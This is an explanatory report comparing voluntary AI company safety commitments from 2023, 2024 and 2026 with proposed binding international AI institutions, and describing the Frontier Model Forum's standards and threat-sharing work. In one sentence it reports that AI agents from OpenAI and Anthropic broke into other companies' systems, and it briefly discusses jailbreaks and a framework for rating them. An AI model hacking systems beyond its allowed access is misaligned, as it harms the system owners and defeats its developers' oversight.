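# Voluntary AI company commitments and the missing binding international institutions

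## What would it mean for company promises to replace a treaty or an agency?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that no law requires companies to make or keep. Seven American developers made the first major set at the White House in July 2023, and further sets followed in Seoul in 2024 and in Washington and Paris in 2026. Over the same years, researchers, the UN Secretary-General and some of the companies' own executives proposed international institutions with legal force over advanced AI. By late November 2026, no treaty or agency had the power to inspect, license or sanction the leading developers worldwide. The substitution claim is that company promises took the place of such binding international institutions.

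### One duty in four forms

Take a single duty, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and suppose a company skips it.

A voluntary commitment rests on the company's word. In the White House fact sheet of July 2023, which an online archive reproduces as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies committed to internal and external security testing before release. A company that skipped the tests would face criticism, but the fact sheet lists no penalty. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments also do not specify how test results should affect the decision to release.

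Under a national law, a regulator enforces the same duty. The legislature decides which models need which tests, and the regulator can fine the company or keep the product off the market. The law covers domestic companies and foreign companies that sell into the country, but hardly anyone else. The European Union's AI Act works like a national law in this respect, but across 27 countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes promises from rules by whether the issuer has a mandate to govern. Companies have no such mandate, so the study excludes their commitments from its count, with one narrow exception.

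A treaty binds states. Each government that ratifies it has a duty to the others to require the tests at home, and a company usually has no obligation until its own government passes the law. A country that stays out has no duty under the treaty, which matters a good deal because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

An international agency adds a permanent staff, and how much that changes depends on what the staff may do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several levels of monitoring. At the least intrusive level, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more demanding agency checks whether each country has adopted the right rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. At the most intrusive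 level, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside them, partly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear sites. The paper warns that states may be harder to persuade as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

A binding international institution is either a treaty that places legal duties on states or an agency with powers such as inspection, licensing or sanction. The models in question are usually "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of their time, but each text sets a different threshold. The White House commitments cover models more powerful than the existing industry frontier. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as one capable enough to put public safety at risk. A model could easily meet only one of these thresholds.

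### What people proposed in 2023

The main proposals of that summer were these:

- An agency modelled on the IAEA would, in OpenAI's version as Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) summarised it, restrict deployment, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.
- A Commission on Frontier AI, the first of four models in Ho and colleagues, would gather experts to agree on the risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate.
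- An Advanced AI Governance Organization, from the same paper, would set international safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring governments and companies together to give poorly served countries access to advanced systems.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, computing power and access to models for technical safety work, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.
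- An International AI Organization, the proposal of Trager and colleagues, would certify countries (not companies) whose regulation met an international standard.

Only some of these institutions would bind anyone. An expert commission and a research laboratory would have no power over a company that wants to release a model. The Governance Organization might, depending on how much monitoring its founders were willing to accept.

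The certification plan has the most detailed enforcement mechanism. Each participating state would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country with lax rules would lose export markets, and possibly chips, without international inspectors having to visit its companies. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly to reassure states that host leading developers, since domestic regulators would deal with the companies and fewer outsiders would see their secrets.

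The most prominent backer of the IAEA model was António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he would favour such an agency. He added that "only member states can create it", according to the Port Stephens Examiner's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog*. His support was therefore in principle, since he could not open negotiations himself.

Some of the people asking for international institutions also worked at companies making the promises. Ho and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, another co-author worked at OpenAI, and two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft. They wrote as researchers, and the Trager paper disclaims any employer's endorsement.

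### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

Footnotes in Trager and colleagues supply several of the dates for the first three months.

- **4 May 2023:** The White House meets the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **22 May 2023:** OpenAI's leaders publish an essay on governing superintelligence.
- **30 May 2023:** Leading AI scientists sign a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
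- **7 June 2023:** The UK announces a global summit on AI safety.
- **12 June 2023:** Guterres backs the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA.
- **July 2023:** Ho and colleagues publish their four institutional models.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices.
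- **August 2023:** Trager and colleagues propose certification of countries.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **21 May 2024:** The UK government publishes the company promises made at the Seoul summit, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- **5 September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature.
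- **March 2025:** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.
- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign a treaty in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports.
- **26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce an AI dialogue, by the date in The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.
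- **29 September 2026:** AI executives and President Trump sign a "morally binding" accord; Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions under it.
- **9 November 2026:** Governments and companies sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security; the French announcement gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.
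- **23 November 2026:** At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asks states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Two of these entries are treaties, so it would be wrong to say that no treaty exists. The Council of Europe's convention binds the states that ratify it, but it creates no inspectorate or licensing body. Work on it was already under way in July 2023, when Ho and colleagues listed it among existing lawmaking efforts, so its adoption is weak evidence about the effects of the companies' promises.

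WAICO is a treaty-based intergovernmental organisation. Anna Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, describes its design from the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Each member has one vote in a council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. It has a secretariat but no permanent independent body of technical experts, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. By 12 August it had 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the EU, so all seven companies from July 2023 are based outside its membership. WAICO may come to matter for technical standards, but it is very different from the agency Guterres had in mind in 2023.

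### Three versions of the claim

People who say that promises replaced regulation can mean quite different things. Much depends on political demand, which is the pressure for binding rules from voters, campaigners, experts, officials and states.

The weak form of the claim is that the promises took up time and attention that could have gone to a treaty or an agency. They almost certainly took some of officials' time, since the White House says it consulted 20 governments about the July 2023 commitments. But that time was lost to a treaty only if someone would otherwise have spent it on one. Good evidence would be a ministry that moved staff from treaty work to the promises, or a summit agenda that dropped treaty work to make room for them. The weak form would be wrong if the same offices handled both without strain, or if work on the promises helped with work on rules. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien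 left open whether the commitments would help build regulation or block it.

The middle form says that the promises lowered demand. The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers tell one randomly chosen group about a voluntary programme, tell a similar group nothing, and ask both how much they want a law. Records of legislators or diplomats citing the promises as a reason to wait would also help, and would be closer to the people who decide. Simple trends can mislead because "lowered" means lower than demand would have been without the promises. Demand could rise every year and the middle form could still be true, if demand would have risen faster without them. It would count against the middle form if demand moved the same way among people who had heard of the promises and comparable people who had not.

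Counting speeches is also a poor way to measure pressure for international rules, because more leaders can raise concerns about AI while asking for less. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report, reports that 135 leaders raised such concerns at the UN's 2026 high-level week, up from three in 2017. It gives no figure from just before the companies made their promises, and a leader who voices concern has not necessarily asked for a treaty. Guterres favoured an IAEA-like agency in 2023 but asked for a "framework" with independent oversight in 2026. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, drawing on AFP, reports that the Bridgetown summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules.

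The strong form of the claim is that states would have started a treaty or an agency if companies had not made the promises. This is a fairly low bar, since opening formal negotiations would count as starting. Supporting evidence would include a draft text, a group of willing states that included the countries hosting the main developers, and some record that these states stopped because the companies had promised to behave. The strong form fails if a state whose consent was essential would have refused anyway, because there would then have been no agency even without the promises.

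Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the structure of the regime within six months. Counting from Bletchley, that deadline fell in early May 2024. On 21 May 2024, governments announced another set of company promises. The timing suggests that the promises replaced a regime, but it fits equally well with governments that never much wanted one and accepted what was on offer. WAICO weighs a little against the strong form of the claim. Its founders hosted none of the seven companies and could write whatever text they liked, yet they still left out compulsory arbitration and a standing expert body.

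None of the three forms depends on what the companies intended. Heading off regulation means taking voluntary action that leads others to stop seeking, or never seek, a stricter binding rule. A company can have this effect without intending it, and a deliberate attempt can fail, so an internal memo about avoiding a treaty would be good evidence of motive but only indirect evidence of effect.

### Why the answer is a matter of probability

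There was only one 2023, and the companies made promises in it. Nobody can rerun the year without them.

Comparing pressure before and after the promises does not solve this. Guterres's endorsement and the White House commitments were 39 days apart, which leaves barely any earlier period to measure. Companies also tend to make promises when pressure on them is high. Unusually high pressure often falls on its own, and if it falls after a promise, the comparison attributes to the promise a decline that would have happened anyway.

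Evidence can still shift the odds. The odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives the strong form a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a cable turns up in which a foreign ministry drops a draft treaty, citing the company promises. If such a cable is four times as likely when the strong form is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. The cable would not be conclusive, because a ministry with other reasons to drop the draft might have cited the promises as a polite excuse.

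The lack of an IAEA for AI is hardly evidence that company promises displaced one, because it would also be missing if rivalry between the great powers had ruled it out from the start. The useful evidence is whatever the two explanations predict differently, such as how demand for a treaty or agency changed in places the promises didn't cover. The accord of September 2026 is another case, but hardly an independent one, since several of the same companies signed it.

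## What exactly did the companies promise?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the strictest of the three. Companies promised to decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and not to build or release a model that exceeded them. The White House commitments of July 2023 required tests and reports but did not limit what a company could release afterwards. The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors, but none of its four requirements limits releases either.

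### The eight White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023. The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and it is more qualified than the fact sheet for the same event. The companies committed to:

- test models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model do harm
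- share information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum for this
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run)
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of origin
- publish reports on what significant new models can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate
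- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report or runs a bounty programme. It would be hard to show that a company had broken the last two, since nearly any research programme would satisfy them. The National Law Review reported that industry leaders thought the commitments matched what the seven companies were already doing. If so, a company could have met many of the commitments without changing anything.

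The promise on weights is fairly specific. The companies agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store the weights securely. But the promise applies only to unreleased weights, so Meta could keep publishing the weights of its Llama models.

The testing promise has the most detail. The companies agreed to develop a red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They promised particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and social harms such as bias. But Fortune (2023) pointed out the day the commitments were announced that they don't identify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

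A model is "within scope" only if it is generative and "overall more powerful" than the "current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2.

"Current" can be read in two ways. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and the promise covers nearly every major model since. If it means the date of each new model's release, the promise covers only models that beat everything then on the market, and a company that was always a close second would never have to test anything. The named examples slightly favour the first reading, but both remain possible.

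"Overall" is also an odd criterion for a safety promise, because a model that was mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scope on either reading.

### What changed in September 2023

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple brought the total to 16 on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The 2024 announcement described the first 15 as American companies, although Cohere is Canadian and Stability is British.

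The eight companies that joined in September signed a different text from the July one. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to models more powerful than the best model the company itself has produced, so it covers each company's next flagship. This was a sensible change, because under the July wording a company whose best model was far behind GPT-4 would have had to overtake the whole industry before the promise applied to it.

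The September scope is therefore usually wider. But it compares a new model with what the company has *produced*, while the July scope compares it with what anyone has *released*. If a company keeps its strongest model in-house and sells a weaker one that still beats every rival, the September wording doesn't cover the weaker model, but the July wording does (at least on the moving reading, and usually on the fixed one).

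The September text also has more qualifications. Companies will red-team in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and their contracts. They need to consider the listed dangers only where these are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Some condition like this was probably necessary, because testing an Adobe photo editor for nuclear expertise would be pointless. But a company has to judge whether a danger is relevant before it runs the test needed to find out.

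### When the 2023 promises expire

In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text also describes the commitments as designed to advance a legal and policy regime for generative AI.

The companies agreed to a text stating that regulation was expected, which is some evidence against the idea that they openly offered their promises as a permanent alternative to law. But the clause committed them to very little, because it doesn't oblige them to support any particular law or to accept one by a certain date.

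The clause is also vague about what would end the promises. It names no jurisdiction, so a company could argue that a European law had released it from its promise in the United States, and a critic could argue the opposite. And it requires only that a law cover "substantially the same issues", not that it be as strict, so a weak law on model testing might end a stronger voluntary promise.

A treaty would probably not trigger the clause until a government turned it into rules for companies, so under their terms the 2023 commitments could have stayed in effect during treaty negotiations and even through ratification.

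### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed in Seoul came from many more places. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* began with 16 organisations:

- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- from the United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
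- from Canada, France and China: Cohere, Mistral and Zhipu.

By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added organisations to the official Seoul page, bringing the total to 20. Neither set of White House commitments has a Chinese or Gulf signatory, so the Seoul list comes closest to the membership an international institution would need.

The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House practices in a single paragraph. These commitments were new for companies such as Zhipu and Mistral, which had not signed in 2023. The paragraph leaves out most of the 2023 detail, including the list of dangers that red-teaming should cover.

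The main addition is the safety framework, a published policy on how a company will handle severe risks. Each signatory undertook to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to do several things:

1. It sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it.
2. It explains how the company will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
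3. It lays out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.

"In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The limit applies to the risk left over after safeguards, so a dangerous ability alone doesn't prevent a release. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that would give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has the necessary knowledge, the company may still release it, provided it adds filters and concludes that they bring the risk back under the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised to stop.

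Each company sets its own thresholds. The thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate", so the government has no veto. Companies can change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The text has no expiry date and no clause that ends the promises when governments introduce regulation.

The thresholds still have meaning even though companies set them. Companies have to explain how they chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and outsiders can compare the results across companies. Under the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A framework with only vague language about responsible development would therefore fall short of what the company signed.

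The commitments offer little to foreign governments. The UK and South Korea announced them as summit hosts, but the text gives the two countries no continuing power over companies based elsewhere. Companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered or a body it appoints. For Google, that is the US government, even though its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

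One clause says that a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. If the United States and China ever agreed on a limit for some dangerous ability, the signatories based in both countries would have promised to take it into account. The drafters apparently saw no conflict between company promises and a treaty, but the clause is very little evidence of whether the promises made governments less eager to negotiate.

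### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 is about a page long, and its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists six signatures besides President Trump's: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed it, which suggests a larger group than these six.

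Many guests at the White House lunch that day did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all* also lists Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and Hock Tan of Broadcom as guests.

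Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and in Seoul but did not sign the third set at its launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all three sets at launch.

One of the signatories seems to have written the first draft. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a text before the lunch. Huang gathered support for it, and Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

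Each company agreed to put four layers of controls in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls deal with areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
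3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor is a real advance. Under the 2023 White House commitments, outside experts tested models by attacking them, but nobody had the job of checking whether the company's own safety system worked. The reference to hacking is also new, and followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

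The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, which does not establish that the model is safe. None of the four layers sets a risk threshold, requires a company to publish the audit or obliges it to hold back a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The audited companies will also help define good practice, since they will meet regularly to agree on standards.

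The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomes the accord, partly because companies can choose an auditor without a government licence. But it asks which agency or document would determine whether internal controls are "robust", and what would happen if a new frontier company didn't sign.

The accord mentions future law much more tentatively than the 2023 text. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the reference vague. The companies also say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them.

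That addition helps the public in one way, because a weak law could not end the promise as it might under the 2023 clause. But the accord drops the 2023 assumption that the arrangement would last only until regulation arrived, and companies instead described one that would work without any regulation.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but a company that breaks a public promise might still face legal trouble in the United States. Cato mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, could act against a company that fails to do what it told the public it would. The same argument could presumably apply to American companies' earlier promises. But the FTC would have to show that a company broke a definite promise, and the word "robust" is vague. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*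 that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

### The three texts compared

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies in July, 8 in September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | 6 companies, plus President Trump |
| Models covered | July: generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. September: more powerful than the company's own best | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", apparently with no definition |
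| Who sets the risk threshold | Nobody; there is none | Each company, with its home government's input "as appropriate" | Nobody; the four layers contain none |
| Who checks | The company and outside experts test the model; nobody checks compliance | The company, which must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An internal team, an external auditor of the company's choice and a board committee |
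| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Expiry | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | None stated; companies may revise their approach if they explain why | None stated; the controls continue whether or not the law requires them |
| Role of foreign governments | No specific power; companies engage with governments in general | Two governments announced the text; home governments may see details withheld from the public | None in the four layers |

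None of the accord's four layers withdraws an earlier promise, so a company that signed in Seoul has still promised not to release a model above its own threshold. The accord's omission of thresholds is therefore less serious for Google or Anthropic than for a company with no earlier commitments.

### What a company could do without breaking its promise on testing

Suppose a company's staff suspect that its new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A rival is about to release a similar model, and the company wants to release its own first.

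A company that signed the July 2023 commitments can argue that they don't apply to a model slightly weaker overall than the best on the market. It can also use a model internally without the promised tests, since those are for "major public releases". The fact sheet that AGORA reproduces leaves out both limits.

The testing commitment should be read as requiring tests before release. It doesn't contain the word "before", but the introduction to the July document mentions making products safe before introducing them to the public. The commitment doesn't specify how long the tests must last or how many testers a company must use, so a company could meet it by hiring two experts for a week.

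If the experts confirm the staff's suspicion, the company may release the model anyway. It then has to publish a report with its safety evaluations, but it can leave out any dangerous abilities it considers irresponsible to disclose. That exception is reasonable because disclosing them could help people misuse the model, but it also means that readers might never learn what the experts found. The company would clearly break the promise only if it released a covered model and skipped the red-teaming, the independent experts or the report.

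The Seoul text closes several of these gaps. A signatory has to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and "as appropriate" before and during training, so keeping a model from the public does not fully exempt the company from assessing it. The company must also compare the results with its own threshold.

A company could still release a model that helps a skilled hacker attack a power grid. It might have set its threshold at a model that carries out such an attack with no human help, which would put this one below the threshold. It might decide that its filters reduce the risk enough, or rewrite its framework before release and publish its reasons. Between May 2024 and the Paris summit, it could also have released the model before publishing a framework at all.

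If a company concludes that the remaining risk exceeds its threshold, it can't release the model. Because the company makes that judgement itself, this rule constrains a company that is honest about its results much more than one inclined to optimism.

Under the 2026 accord, the company would need controls that monitor the model's hacking ability during training and deployment. None of the four layers specifically requires a test before release. If the monitoring detects the ability, the internal team and the auditor would both confirm that the monitoring works, though the auditor might do so months after the release because the accord has no timeline. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any issues. But the company may decide that the ability is a selling point rather than an issue, because many customers want a model that can find security holes in order to repair them.

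The accord is stricter about what the model does on its own. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Neither earlier text promises this. Taken literally, it means that a company has broken its promise if one of its agents breaks into a system even once. The company would probably reply that it had promised robust controls, not perfect ones, and the accord appoints nobody to decide which reading is right.

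## What does the Frontier Model Forum do that an international agency would do?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six American member companies, publishes technical guidance, funds some research and passes warnings between its members. An international agency would probably do all of this too. But the Forum doesn't inspect or license anyone, and no government has a seat on its board.

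### Who runs it and who pays

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum five days after promising the White House to set up or join such a body, so they had presumably planned it before they signed. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders called it "one vehicle" for safety work, credited governments, the OECD and the G7 with important contributions, and did not offer the Forum as an alternative to public institutions.

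Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, bringing it to six members. Its membership was the same in June 2026, when its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but were not on his list of members.

The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership is fairly loose. According to its *Our mission*, a member's model should outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company could be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify. Members also need a track record on safety and a clear intention to contribute. None of these requirements excludes foreign companies.

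The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations. It says it does not lobby, though its members do their own lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, and at least four of them work in policy or global affairs. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In September 2026, the Forum's description of its governance mentioned the director and the board of company representatives, but no advisory board.

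Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, an average of $500,000 per member. That can pay for a small staff who write reports and organise meetings, but not for inspectors at data centres around the world.

A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and companies can all use the test. The fund is a very small version of the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023.

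### The Forum and an agency, task by task

The proposals of 2023 gave international institutions seven main tasks. The Forum does some of the first three.

| Task | What the Forum does | For whom | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building agreement on the science | Runs expert groups and funds research | Mainly members, though anyone can read its briefs | Briefs and some of the research, but not the meetings |
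| Setting standards | Publishes guidance that nobody has to follow | Members and anyone who adopts it | The guidance |
| Sharing threat information | Runs a voluntary exchange | Members only, as of May 2026 | The types of information and permitted uses, but not the full agreement or the number of warnings |
| Inspecting | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Certifying or licensing | Nothing, apart from screening new members | Companies that want to join | The entry criteria |
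| Enforcing | Has announced no penalties | Nobody | Nothing |
| Giving other states a voice | Sometimes invites public comments | Anyone who writes in | The invitation |

**Agreement on the science.** The Forum's biosafety group met every two months, with experts from inside and outside the member companies. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or safeguards. This work is useful because the companies know a lot about their own models that nobody else does. But a government without a leading AI company has little reason to accept six American firms' assessment of how dangerous their products are. An expert commission modeled on the climate panel would have members from many countries, partly so that their governments would trust its findings.

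**Standards.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. Many explain how to write or apply the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that, by February 2026, every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This does not show whether members follow their frameworks.

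The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open the most political decision, which is which risks are worth the benefits. It states that this decision "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". Each company decides for itself until that discussion takes place.

In November 2026, the Forum made its most ambitious attempt at a standard, a method for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The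 Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they don't, a company could rate a serious jailbreak as minor and fix it late without breaking any rule.

The Forum comes closest to doing an agency's job in sharing threat information. In March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

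If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's models, it can send Google the details through the Forum. Google may use them to repair its safeguards or improve its tests, but not to make its model more attractive to customers. A company outside the Forum may have the same weakness and not be warned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members. It reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, but it gives no figures, and outsiders can't tell whether any company withheld its most serious discovery.

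An agency would also want to hear about accidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. The Forum runs only voluntary sharing. It also recommends that sharing shouldn't trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. That is probably true, but without that duty, a regulator can't count on learning what the members tell each other.

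**Inspection and certification.** The Forum has published a report on third-party assessments, but it doesn't send anyone to carry them out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to inspection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan to place independent evaluators inside companies, with access to internal systems much like an employee's. Those evaluators would need the company's invitation, whereas an inspectorate with legal powers could enter without the company's consent.

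A company that fails to get into the Forum can still release the same models, so membership does not work as a licence. Membership may look like a certificate because applicants need a safety record.

The full sharing agreement is not public, and one commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell how the Forum would enforce it, "if at all". The agreement covers only the sharing of warnings, and the Forum has no known power to stop a member from releasing a model.

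**A voice for other states.** Foreign governments, like anyone else, can comment on the jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review the comments in consultation with its members. A country whose banks or hospitals depend on these models therefore has no more formal influence than any other commenter.

### Why the companies wanted permission to cooperate

American competition law limits what companies can agree to through the Forum. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, according to Lawfare in March 2026. This test suits safety work poorly because preventing a cyberattack does not obviously benefit competition.

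The antitrust risk depends on what companies share or agree to do. Warning each other about a jailbreak on products already in use probably doesn't restrain competition. Testing each other's unreleased models is riskier, because each company learns what its rival is about to launch. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. An agreement to delay new models until safety research catches up is the riskiest of the three, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

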